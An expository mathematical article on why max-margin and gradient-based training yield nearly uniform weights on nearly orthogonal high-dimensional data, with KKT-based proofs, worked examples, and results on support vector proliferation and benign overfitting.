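# The bias of max-margin and gradient-based training toward uniform classifiers in high dimensions

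## Margins, implicit bias and uniform weights

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, and training sets the rule's parameters from labelled examples. When a classifier has far more parameters than examples, and the examples lie nearly at right angles to one another, several common training methods approach a solution in which all the examples have similar weights. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, called such solutions τ-uniform and used them to prove that a model can memorise wrong labels and still classify new data well. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data, even without an added penalty that favours them.

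The simplest case has two labels, +1 and −1. Each of the n training points consists of an input x_i, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y_i. A linear classifier has a vector w of d weights and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. If d is larger than n, the classifier is overparameterised. If, in addition, no input is a linear combination of the others, then for any labels, even random ones, more than one w fits the training data. For example, suppose the only training point is (1, 0) in the plane, with label +1. Every w with a positive first entry classifies it correctly, whatever the second entry is, so the training data don't determine the label of a new point at (0, 1). Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that infinitely many directions of w label the training set correctly, but only some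 of them do well on new points.

### The max-margin problem

The margin of a training point is its label times the classifier's output, y_i⟨w, x_i⟩. It is positive when the prediction is right. Doubling w doubles every margin without changing a single prediction, so comparisons between classifiers use the normalised margin, which divides by the length ‖w‖. The max-margin classifier is the solution of

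minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

In the linear case, the problem is also called the hard-margin support vector machine. Finding the shortest vector that satisfies its constraints is equivalent to maximising the margin. Any w that fits the data can be rescaled so that its smallest margin is exactly 1. Its smallest normalised margin is then 1/‖w‖, which is largest for the shortest w.

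The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the solution. They attach to each training point a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and require, besides the constraints themselves, that

w = Σ λ_i y_i x_i, and λ_i = 0 whenever the margin of point i exceeds 1.

We get the first equation by setting the derivative of ½‖w‖² − Σ λ_i (y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ − 1) with respect to w to zero. It makes the solution a weighted sum of the training points, each with the sign of its label. A point with a positive multiplier is a support vector. Since the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so any w that satisfies them with some choice of multipliers is the max-margin classifier.

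In low dimension, usually only some of the training points are support vectors, as five points in the plane illustrate. Let (1, 1), (1, −1), (3, 0) and (4, 2) have label +1 and (−2, 1) have label −1. The vector w = (1, 0) gives margins of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 2, and it equals ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). So the first two points are support vectors with multiplier ½. The other three have multiplier zero, and deleting them would not change the classifier.

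### Where training ends up

Gradient descent takes repeated small steps to reduce a loss that has no explicit preference for short vectors. The loss is typically the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) or the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, summed over the training points. Both losses approach zero as the margin grows, without reaching it. If some w separates the data, then no finite w minimises the total, and ‖w‖ grows without limit during training. However, predictions depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, which can still approach a limit, and this is called convergence in direction.

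Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction does settle, and that it settles on the max-margin classifier. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, which is negligible next to log t. The reason lies in the exponential tail of the loss. Each step adds to w a multiple of every y_i x_i, and with the exponential loss that multiple is proportional to e^(−m). Suppose the smallest margin has reached 10 and another point has margin 20. The second point now contributes about 22,000 times less than the first, and the gap widens as w grows. In the end only the points with the smallest margin still move the classifier, so w becomes a non-negative combination of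 those points, as the KKT conditions demand.

For almost all datasets, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks very slowly, like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, only halves that distance. A theorem about the limit therefore may not hold for the classifier after a realistic amount of training, though Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that much shorter runs give a large enough margin on a large enough part of the data.

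For neural networks the corresponding result is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies the output f(x; θ) by c^L for some fixed L. A linear classifier has L = 1. A ReLU network, whose units compute max(z, 0), has L equal to its number of layers if it has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) and no skip connections between layers. The max-margin problem is still to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1. In the KKT conditions, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters replaces the input, so θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i; θ).

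Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their theorem applies once the total loss drops below the loss of a single point with margin zero (log 2 for the logistic loss, 1 for the exponential). Every point must then have a positive margin, because a single misclassified point would have at least that much loss. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero, and any direction that the parameters keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point. The theorem doesn't show that the parameters settle on one direction, and Lyu and Li gave a smooth homogeneous function on which they circle forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge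 for networks built from the usual kinds of layers, by showing that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Neither result needs a wide network or a particular initialisation.

A KKT point of a network need not be the best solution, because the constraints are no longer linear in the parameters, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and two hidden ReLU units. At the start, the first unit is active on both inputs and the second on neither. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so the second unit never changes and the first has to fit both inputs. Its weights turn towards (0, 1), a direction in which each input has a component of only ¼, so they have to be large to compensate. Gradient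 flow converges in direction to a KKT point with squared norm 8, whereas a solution with one unit for each input needs only about 3.9. The KKT point is not even a local optimum, and the gap grows without bound as the two inputs approach opposite directions. Standard random initialisation produces this kind of start with constant probability.

The results above apply to gradient descent and gradient flow. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the popular optimisers Adam and Muon can maximise margins defined by other norms when the learning rate decays. With more common learning-rate schedules, Adam may not maximise any fixed margin, according to *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026).

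### Nearly orthogonal data and uniform classifiers

Knowing that a classifier solves the max-margin problem does not yet tell us what it looks like, since the multipliers generally have no closed formula. Nearly orthogonal data are an exception of sorts. Frei and colleagues call training data p-orthogonal if

(smallest ‖x_i‖²) ≥ p · R² · n · (largest |⟨x_i, x_j⟩| over pairs of different points),

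where R² is the largest squared norm of a training point divided by the smallest. One can read the condition as a comparison of influences. If w is a weighted sum of the training points, the output at x_k has a part proportional to ‖x_k‖², which comes from x_k itself, and up to n − 1 parts proportional to the inner products of x_k with the other points. A large p means that the first part outweighs all the others together, even if they all push the same way. "Nearly orthogonal" is shorthand for p being large enough for the theorem in question.

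High dimension often produces such data without any special design. If the inputs have d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, their squared norms are close to d and their inner products are of order √d, so d must be large compared with n√d, or equivalently with n². *Implicit Regularization and Benign Overfitting for Neural Networks in High Dimensions* (Frei, 2023) gives this example, with logarithmic factors. It also gives one where high dimension does not help. If a single entry has a very large variance, all the points line up along it and their inner products are large whatever d is.

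A linear classifier with weight vector w is τ-uniform if w = Σ s_i y_i x_i, where every s_i is positive and the largest is at most τ times the smallest. When τ = 1, all the s_i are equal, so w is proportional to the average of the y_i x_i.

Three points make this concrete. Take x_1 = (10, 1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 10, 1) with label +1, and x_3 = (1, 0, 10) with label −1. Each has squared norm 101, and each pair has inner product 10, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Hence R² = 1 and p = 101/(3 × 10), or about 3.4. Requiring all three margins to equal 1 gives three linear equations for the multipliers:

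| Point | Label | Margin | Multiplier λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| (0, 10, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| (1, 0, 10) | −1 | 1 | 0.0119 |

All the multipliers are positive, so the KKT conditions hold and this is the max-margin classifier. All three points are support vectors, and τ is 1.18. The third point has a slightly larger weight because the other two, which have the opposite label, push its output toward the wrong sign. If the points were exactly perpendicular, they would not affect each other's outputs, and each multiplier would be 1/‖x_i‖², here 0.0099. This formula also explains why R² appears in the definitions. A perpendicular point half as long needs four times the weight to reach margin 1, so perpendicular points get equal weights only if they have equal length. Frei and colleagues turned this into a general upper bound on τ that holds for p ≥ 3.

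A support vector machine's weights are far from uniform in the classical setting, where the number of training points n is much larger than the dimension d. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, quote Buhot and Gordon's calculation that, for separable Gaussian data in this setting, the fraction of training points that are support vectors is about 0.952 d/n. With twenty points per dimension, that is just under 5 per cent, and the rest have weight zero. When d is much larger than n, the fraction approaches 1.

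Sparsity used to be a reason to trust the method, because classical bounds on the test error, the error rate on new data, grow in proportion to the fraction of training points that are support vectors. If every point is a support vector, these bounds guarantee nothing. Other bounds depend on the size of the margin, and Vardi uses these to explain why max-margin linear classifiers generalise. But Hsu and colleagues point out that in the high-dimensional settings they study, the margin bounds also never fall below a fixed constant, so any low test error in those settings needs another explanation.

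The puzzle is greatest when some of the training labels are wrong. Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still has a test error close to the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest w whose output equals the label on every training point. They found that there must be many more unimportant directions than training points, so that the effect of the noise can be spread thinly over them. In classification, the usual model flips each label with probability η below one half, called the label noise rate. No classifier can then have an error below η on equally noisy test data, so overfitting is benign if the test error is close to η. Most of this theory leaves out the intercept, a constant added to the output,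 which practitioners almost always include. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the theory to classifiers with an intercept and finds that the asymptotic threshold is unchanged when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

Uniform weights are not sufficient for low test error, and they may not be necessary. Because p-orthogonality is a condition on the inputs alone, the max-margin classifier is still close to uniform when nearly orthogonal points are labeled by coin toss, yet its error on new coin-toss labels is one half. Uniformity could still help when only a minority of labels are wrong, since no point has much more influence than any other and the correct labels should outvote the wrong ones. The questions are therefore which data, models and training methods produce uniform weights, and whether uniformity causes low test error where the two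 occur together or both are effects of high dimension.

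## The linear max-margin classifier on nearly orthogonal data

Frei and colleagues proved that on p-orthogonal data with p ≥ 3, the max-margin classifier is τ-uniform with

τ = R²(1 + 2/(pR² − 2)).

The labels don't appear in the formula, and n and d affect it only through p and R². The proof is short and uses only the KKT conditions.

### The proof

Write the max-margin classifier as ŵ = Σ λ_i y_i x_i. Let R_min² and R_max² be the smallest and largest squared norms, so that R² = R_max²/R_min², and let ζ be the largest absolute inner product between two different points. The p-orthogonality condition then reads

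nζ ≤ R_min²/(pR²).

The margin of point j splits into two parts:

y_j⟨ŵ, x_j⟩ = λ_j‖x_j‖² + Σ_{i≠j} λ_i y_i y_j⟨x_i, x_j⟩.

The term λ_j‖x_j‖² is the point's own contribution. The sum is the interference from the other points, which can be positive or negative. It has fewer than n terms, each at most λ_max ζ in absolute value, where λ_max is the largest multiplier. So the absolute value of the interference is at most λ_max R_min²/(pR²).

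To bound the multipliers from above, take the point whose multiplier is λ_max. Its own contribution is at least λ_max R_min². Even if all the other points push it toward the wrong label, its margin is at least

λ_max R_min² (1 − 1/(pR²)).

Suppose this were greater than 1. The KKT conditions say that a point with margin above 1 has multiplier zero, so the largest multiplier would be zero, and ŵ would be the zero vector, which classifies nothing. Hence

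λ_max ≤ 1 / [R_min² (1 − 1/(pR²))].

The lower bound comes from the requirement that every point reach a margin of 1. Point j contributes at most λ_j R_max² to its own margin. By the upper bound just found, the interference adds at most 1/(pR² − 1). With points of equal length and p = 3, that is one half, so the other points can supply at most half of the margin and point j has to supply the rest. In general,

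λ_j ≥ (1/R_max²) (1 − 1/(pR² − 1)).

Dividing the upper bound by the lower one gives R² · pR²/(pR² − 2), which is the τ in the proposition.

The lower bound is positive whenever pR² exceeds 2, so the argument also works for some p below 3, but τ grows without limit as pR² approaches 2. Assuming p ≥ 3 keeps τ at or below 3R². For points of length 1, the bounds are as follows:

| p | Smallest possible λ_i | Largest possible λ_i | τ |
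|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

As p grows, the classifier approaches a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which anyone could compute without solving an optimisation problem at all.

Because all the multipliers are positive, all the margins are exactly 1. The max-margin classifier is therefore also the minimum-norm interpolator, and we can find its weights by solving n linear equations.

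The lower bound also roughly determines the width of the margin. Taking the inner product of ŵ = Σ λ_i y_i x_i with ŵ, and using the fact that every margin is 1, gives ‖ŵ‖² = Σ λ_i. For unit-length points with p ≥ 3, this sum is at least n/2, so the normalised margin 1/‖ŵ‖ is at most √(2/n). Standard margin bounds on the test error are proportional to ‖ŵ‖/√n for such points, and this ratio is at least about 0.7 for any n. Hsu and colleagues pointed out this difficulty, which here follows directly from uniformity, because the weight vector must be long if every point has its own weight.

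### Ten points with equal inner products

An example with an exact solution shows how the weights behave within these bounds. It has ten points of length 1, and every pair has the same inner product ρ, between 0 and 1. Eight points have label +1 and two have label −1. Here R² = 1 and p = 1/(10ρ).

Points with the same label are interchangeable, so the eight positive points share a weight a and the two negative points share a weight b. The ten equations then reduce to two. A positive point has seven others on its side and two against it, while a negative point has one on its side and eight against it:

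a + 7ρa − 2ρb = 1

b + ρb − 8ρa = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so they equal each other. Collecting terms gives (1 + 15ρ)a = (1 + 3ρ)b, or

b/a = (1 + 15ρ)/(1 + 3ρ).

Putting this back into either equation gives the weights themselves:

a = (1 + 3ρ)/[(1 − ρ)(1 + 9ρ)] and b = (1 + 15ρ)/[(1 − ρ)(1 + 9ρ)].

Both are positive, so this is the max-margin classifier.

| ρ | p | Majority weight a | Minority weight b | b/a | τ from the proposition |
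|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.995 | 1.007 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.954 | 1.066 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1/30 | 3 | 0.875 | 1.194 | 1.36 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.760 | 1.462 | 1.92 | does not apply |

At p = 3 the true ratio is 1.36, well below the guaranteed bound of 3. At p = 1 the proposition no longer applies, but the weights differ by less than a factor of two. The ratio reaches 3 only at ρ = 1/3, and it never exceeds 4, even when the points are almost parallel. The condition is therefore sufficient for similar weights but far from necessary. In the last row, the angles are about the same as in the earlier three-point example, where p was 3.4, but p is only 1 because there are ten points.

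Like the lone negative point in that example, each minority point gets a larger weight because eight points count against it and only one counts for it.

However, this depends on the inner products being positive. If every pair has inner product −ρ instead, points with the same label hurt each other, points with opposite labels help each other, and the minority gets the smaller weights. This version also shows that the proposition can't be improved in general. Let n − 1 points have one label and a single point the other, and set every inner product to −1/(pn). The same algebra gives a majority-to-minority ratio of

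(1 − 1/(pn)) / (1 − (2n − 3)/(pn)),

which approaches p/(p − 2) as n grows. That is exactly the τ in the proposition for R² = 1. With p = 3, the ratio is 2.23 for ten points, 2.90 for a hundred and 2.99 for a thousand. The arrangement combines the two worst cases in the proof: the majority points all hurt one another, which pushes their multipliers up to the upper bound, and they all help the lone point, which therefore needs very little weight of its own. So the bound is loose for the first ten-point example but not for every dataset.

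### Similar weights for points, unequal weights for classes

Even when individual points have similar weights, the class with more points can have a larger total weight. In the ten-point example with p = 3, the eight positive points have a total weight of 7.0 and the two negative points a total of 2.4, although each negative point has a larger weight than each positive point.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, worked out the effect for classes that are Gaussian clouds with perpendicular centres. They approximated the inner products between training points by their expected values, after which the weight of a point depends only on its class. For two classes and no intercept, their formula gives each point in class i the weight

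1/(N_i‖μ_i‖² + σ²d),

where N_i is the number of training points in the class, μ_i is its centre and σ² is the variance of each coordinate around the centre. Points in a larger class get smaller weights, because they share a centre and so help one another more. In the scaling that Mor and Carmon chose, the term σ²d stays fixed while ‖μ_i‖² shrinks as d grows, and the weights of the two classes become equal.

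The classifier is then the sum of the points in one class minus the sum of the points in the other, and the larger class dominates it. Mor and Carmon attribute the max-margin classifier's high error on small classes to noise from the larger class. One remedy they analysed is to require a larger margin for points in small classes, which raises their weights in proportion. For classifiers with an intercept, the best margins in the high-dimensional limit are inversely proportional to class size, so each class has the same total weight and individual points in smaller classes have larger weights. Uniform weights can therefore cause poor generalisation when the classes are of very different sizes.

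### Unequal lengths

Being perpendicular doesn't by itself give points similar weights, since perpendicular points have multipliers λ_i = 1/‖x_i‖², which depend on their lengths. As p tends to infinity, τ tends to R² rather than to 1, and exactly perpendicular points attain this limit. Their contributions to ŵ differ less than their weights do, because each point contributes the vector λ_i y_i x_i, whose length is 1/‖x_i‖. A point one third as long as another has nine times the weight but contributes a vector only three times as long.

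Unequal lengths also make the orthogonality condition harder to meet, because it too depends on R². If the longest point is twice as long as the shortest, then R² = 4, and for a given p the largest inner product relative to R_min² must be four times smaller than for points of equal length. Data that meet this condition with p = 3 have a guaranteed τ of 4.8.

Rescaling every input to length 1 before training avoids both problems. Then R² = 1, and p depends only on n and the angles between points. But rescaling also changes the classifier, since requiring a margin of 1 on the rescaled inputs is a different constraint from requiring it on the original ones.

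Unequal weights apparently do little harm, at least in the model of Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. Each input there is yμ + z, where y is the correct label, μ is a fixed signal and z is noise. Earlier work on this model assumed that the noise vectors were nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Hashimoto and colleagues rescaled each noise vector to length 1 in the analysis, though not in the data, and showed that near-orthogonality is enough for benign overfitting, with only mild limits on how much the lengths vary. When labels are noisy, the noise vectors must be closer to perpendicular as the ratio of the longest length to a typical length grows.

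They also solved the case in which the labels are correct and the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ. Their solution implies weights proportional to 1/‖z_i‖², as in the case without a signal. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest therefore equals the ratio of the largest squared length to the smallest, which can be large. So a low test error in this model doesn't require τ to be close to 1. It matters more that each point's noise has little effect on the output at any other point, which near-orthogonality directly ensures.

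### How many dimensions the condition takes

For Gaussian inputs, whether the data are p-orthogonal depends on the largest inner product between any two inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that if the variance is spread over many directions, with probability at least 1 − n^(−10) all squared norms are close to d and all inner products are at most of order √(d log n).

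The logarithm comes from the number of pairs. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, then for a fixed x_j the inner product ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x_j‖, or about √d. The probability that a Gaussian variable lies more than t standard deviations from its mean falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among about n²/2 pairs, the most extreme one is therefore around 2√(log n) standard deviations out. Setting ζ = 2√(d log n) and R² = 1 in the condition d ≥ pnζ gives

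d ≥ 4p²n² log n.

For n = 100 and p = 3, the required dimension is about 1.7 million. This estimate is slightly high because it uses 4.3√d for the largest of the 4,950 inner products, which is typically nearer 3.8√d. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 1.3 million. Doubling the number of points more than quadruples the required dimension.

A signal that many points share increases the required dimension further. If the inputs form two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, every inner product contains a term of size ‖μ‖², so d also has to be much larger than n‖μ‖². In the same 2022 paper, Frei and colleagues consider signals whose length grows as a power of the dimension, ‖μ‖ = d^β with β below one half. Then d must be much larger than both n² and n^(1/(1−2β)). With β = 0.4, n^(1/(1−2β)) is n⁵, which is ten billion for a hundred points.

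Common benchmark datasets are far from this regime. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels, which makes 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 3,072 dimensions. The table compares these figures with the Gaussian estimate for p = 3.

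| Data | Training points n | Actual dimension d | Dimension needed for p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, small sample | 10 | – | 8,300 |
| Gaussian, larger sample | 100 | – | 1.7 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | about 1 trillion |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 1.4 trillion |

By the same estimate, Gaussian data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 would satisfy the condition for about six training points, and data with as many dimensions as MNIST would satisfy it for three or four.

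When there are more points than dimensions, no data distribution, Gaussian or not, can satisfy the condition with p at least 1. The condition would make each point's squared norm exceed the sum of its absolute inner products with all the others. A standard result on matrices then implies that the points are linearly independent, which is impossible with more points than dimensions. For CIFAR-10, p can be at most about 0.001. This follows from the Welch bound, which limits how close to perpendicular many vectors can be: any 50,000 unit vectors in 3,072 dimensions include a pair with an inner product of at least 0.017 in absolute value. Near-orthogonality is even harder to achieve before the images are centred, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are the inner products between images.

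Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, object that requiring d of order n² log n "highly restricts the applicability of these results" to benign overfitting in practice. Their theorem needs only d of order n, because it relies on the classifier having a nearly maximal margin instead of on near-orthogonality. MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't meet even this requirement when a model is trained on the full set of raw pixels, because they have far fewer dimensions than images.

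Much of the n² arises because the proof adds up the absolute values of the inner products, as if the interference from all the other points could have the same sign. It does in the example with negative inner products. In Gaussian data the signs are random and the terms mostly cancel, so the total interference at a point is of order √(nd) times a typical weight, rather than n√(d log n) times. For n = 100 and d = 1.3 million, the proposition guarantees only that the weights are within a factor of 3, but by this estimate the largest weight is about 5 per cent above the smallest. The same cancellation is why all the training points can become support vectors at a much lower dimension, not far above n.

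## When every training point is a support vector

If the max-margin classifier is τ-uniform, all its weights are positive, so every training point is a support vector. The converse is false, because positive weights can still differ by a factor of a thousand. Hsu and colleagues call the weaker property support vector proliferation. For Gaussian data, proliferation requires a dimension of order n log n, whereas the near-orthogonality argument requires one of order n² log n.

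### A test for proliferation

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs x_i, let y be the vector of their labels, and let G = XXᵀ be the Gram matrix, with entries ⟨x_i, x_j⟩. If the inputs are linearly independent, G has an inverse, and the minimum-norm interpolator is w = Σ α_i x_i with α = G⁻¹y. Hsu and colleagues proved that every training point is a support vector exactly when y_i α_i is positive for every i.

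If all the y_i α_i are positive, we can write the interpolator as w = Σ λ_i y_i x_i with multipliers λ_i = y_i α_i. All its margins are 1, so it satisfies the KKT conditions and is the max-margin classifier. Conversely, if every point is a support vector, as on nearly orthogonal data, the max-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator. Its coefficients G⁻¹y have the same signs as the labels because the multipliers are positive.

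The test can fail with two points in the plane, such as (1, 0) and (2, 1), both with label +1. The interpolator is (1, −1), with α = (3, −1), so the second point fails the test. The max-margin classifier is the shorter vector (1, 0), which gives the second point a margin of 2, so that point is not a support vector. The interpolator is longer because it must bring that margin down to 1.

Inverting G in blocks gives a more informative version of the test:

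y_i α_i = (1 − m_i)/r_i².

Here m_i is the margin that point i gets from the interpolator trained on the other n − 1 points, and r_i is the distance from x_i to the span of the other inputs. The weight is positive exactly when m_i is below 1, meaning the other points don't already give point i the required margin. In the example, the first point alone gives the second a margin of 2, and r_2 = 1, so the formula correctly gives −1.

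### Sufficient conditions

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, first noticed proliferation in plots of classifiers built from sines and cosines. They then proved it for Gaussian inputs. If the entries are independent with variance 1 and the labels are fixed in advance, every point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n whenever

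d > 10 n log n + n − 1.

For a hundred points, that is about 4,700 dimensions. Gradient descent then leads to the same classifier with the logistic loss and the square loss, if training with the square loss starts from zero.

When some directions have more variance than others, the raw dimension is misleading. Hsu and colleagues use two effective dimensions instead. If the variances are v_1, …, v_d, then

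d₂ = (Σ v_j)²/Σ v_j² and d_∞ = Σ v_j / max v_j.

Both d₂ and d_∞ equal d when all the variances are equal, and both are small when a few directions dominate. For unequal variances, Muthukumar and colleagues required d₂ to be much larger than n² log n and d_∞ to be much larger than n^(3/2) log n. Hsu and colleagues showed that it is enough for d₂ to be much larger than n and d_∞ to be much larger than n log n. Their theorem also covers non-Gaussian inputs with independent entries, as long as the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and allows each label to depend on its own input. They proved a similar result for inputs taken from the rows of a random orthogonal matrix, whose entries are not independent.

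One illustration has 32 training points and 32,769 sine and cosine features. With one weighting of the frequencies, d₂ is 108, d_∞ is 22, and all 32 points are support vectors. A weighting that favours low frequencies more strongly leaves the raw dimension unchanged but lowers d₂ to 3.2 and d_∞ to 2.2, and only 18 points are support vectors. In the first case, every point is a support vector even though d_∞ is well below n log n, which is 111, so the sufficient condition isn't necessary for features of this kind.

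### The transition at 2n log n

A dimension proportional to n gives almost every point a positive weight, but not quite every point. Buhot and Gordon's formula for Gaussian data, as Hsu and colleagues quote it, puts the fraction of points that are not support vectors at about

√(2n/(πd)) · e^(−d/(2n))

when d is much larger than n. At d = 10n this is 0.17 per cent. A sample of a hundred will usually have no such point, but a sample of ten thousand will have about seventeen. To keep the expected number below one as n grows, d/n has to grow like log n.

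Hsu and colleagues proved only part of this. For independent Gaussian entries and fixed labels, they showed that proliferation fails with at least some constant probability if d is proportional to n. The guarantee is weak because their proof considers only the chance that one particular point fails the test, although a failure at any of the n points would prevent proliferation. With n = 100 and d = 500, the guaranteed failure probability is just over 1 per cent.

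Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, closed the gap. They set aside a small group of points and showed that the largest m_i in the group behaves like the maximum of independent Gaussian variables. This gives a lower bound of order n log n for inputs with independent sub-Gaussian entries (those with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's), provided no single entry has too much of the variance. For Gaussian entries of equal variance, they found that the constant is exactly 2. As n grows, the probability of proliferation tends to 0 if d = (2 − ε)n log n and to 1 if d = (2 + ε)n log n.

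The 2 in the threshold 2n log n comes from the formula for the weights. Given the other points, m_i is Gaussian with mean zero and variance close to n/d. The largest of n standard Gaussian variables is about √(2 log n), so the largest m_i is about √(2n log n/d). This is below 1 when d exceeds 2n log n.

The theorem still holds if ε shrinks as n grows, provided it shrinks no faster than a constant divided by √(log n). The range of d over which the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 is therefore at most of order n√(log n), and Ardeshir and colleagues left open whether it is narrower. Treating the m_i as independent suggests a width of order n. For n = 100, this approximation gives a probability of 0.1 near d = 490, about 0.8 at d = 2n log n ≈ 921, and 0.9 near d = 1,040, so the change is still gradual at that size.

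That agrees with their simulations, in which the curve d = 2n log n lies close to the 80 per cent level. They used 40 to 100 points, 100 to 1,000 dimensions and 400 trials for each combination, with half the labels positive. The entries came from six distributions, including coin tosses and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, and the transition looked to be in the same place for all six. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distributions behave identically at these sample sizes, but not the hypothesis that the differences vanish as n grows (p-value 0.253). The simulations are good evidence for the location of the transition but provide little evidence about its width, since √(log n) changes by only 12 per cent between 40 and 100 points.

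One of the six distributions was a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. Two such inputs have an inner product of about d and squared lengths of about 2d, so the angle between them is about 60 degrees. This is far from orthogonal, yet proliferation sets in at the same dimension. The part that all inputs share largely cancels when half the labels are positive and half negative. Even with unbalanced labels, the earlier example with equal inner products had positive weights no matter how close to parallel the points were.

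Proliferation doesn't require independent entries either. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) proves it for kernel methods, which map inputs to many features that depend on one another. In the paper's model, the interpolator is close to a shrunken copy of 2P(y = 1 | x) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The interpolator's outputs at points left out of training therefore stay below 1 in absolute value, so every point passes the test for being a support vector.

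A strong shared signal makes proliferation less likely, because it raises a point's margin before that point is added to the training set. In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020), Wang and Thrampoulidis found that, for two Gaussian clouds, a larger proportion of training points are support vectors when the cloud centres are closer to the origin.

### How equal the weights are

None of these theorems bounds the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and Ardeshir and colleagues' simulations recorded only whether all the weights were positive. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances and fixed labels, though, the formula for the weights gives a good estimate. The distances r_i are almost the same for all points, so the weights are nearly proportional to 1 − m_i. If d is k times 2n log n, the m_i range from about −1/√k to 1/√k, and the ratio is about

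(√k + 1)/(√k − 1).

| k | d for n = 100 | Smallest weight ÷ average | Largest weight ÷ average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 921 | 0 | 2 | no finite bound |
| 2 | 1,842 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3,684 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 23,026 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 | 1.7 million | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

These large-sample values somewhat overstate the spread for a hundred points. The proposition of Frei and colleagues guarantees a ratio of at most 3 at the dimension in the last row. By this estimate, Gaussian data already reach that ratio at four times the proliferation threshold. So the weights are positive but very unequal only at dimensions within a small multiple of the threshold, not over a wide range between n log n and n² log n.

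Part of the gap between n log n and n² log n comes from the labels that each result covers. The near-orthogonality guarantee holds for every labelling, including one chosen after seeing the inputs, and covering such labellings requires a dimension of order n². If x_1 has the label +1 and every other x_j is labelled with the sign of ⟨x_1, x_j⟩, all the other points push x_1 toward its correct label, and m_1 is about n√(2/(πd)). This exceeds 1 unless d is at least about 0.64n². For ten thousand points that is 64 million dimensions, while 2n log n is about 184,000. The results of order n log n avoid this case because in their setting no label depends on the other inputs. The guarantee's logarithm and large constant come from bounding every inner product by the largest one.

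*Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) proves a theorem about the weights themselves when n stays fixed and d tends to infinity. The classifier has an intercept, and the two classes have noise spread over many directions. Without outliers, all the points in a class have the same limiting weight, which is inversely proportional to the class size.

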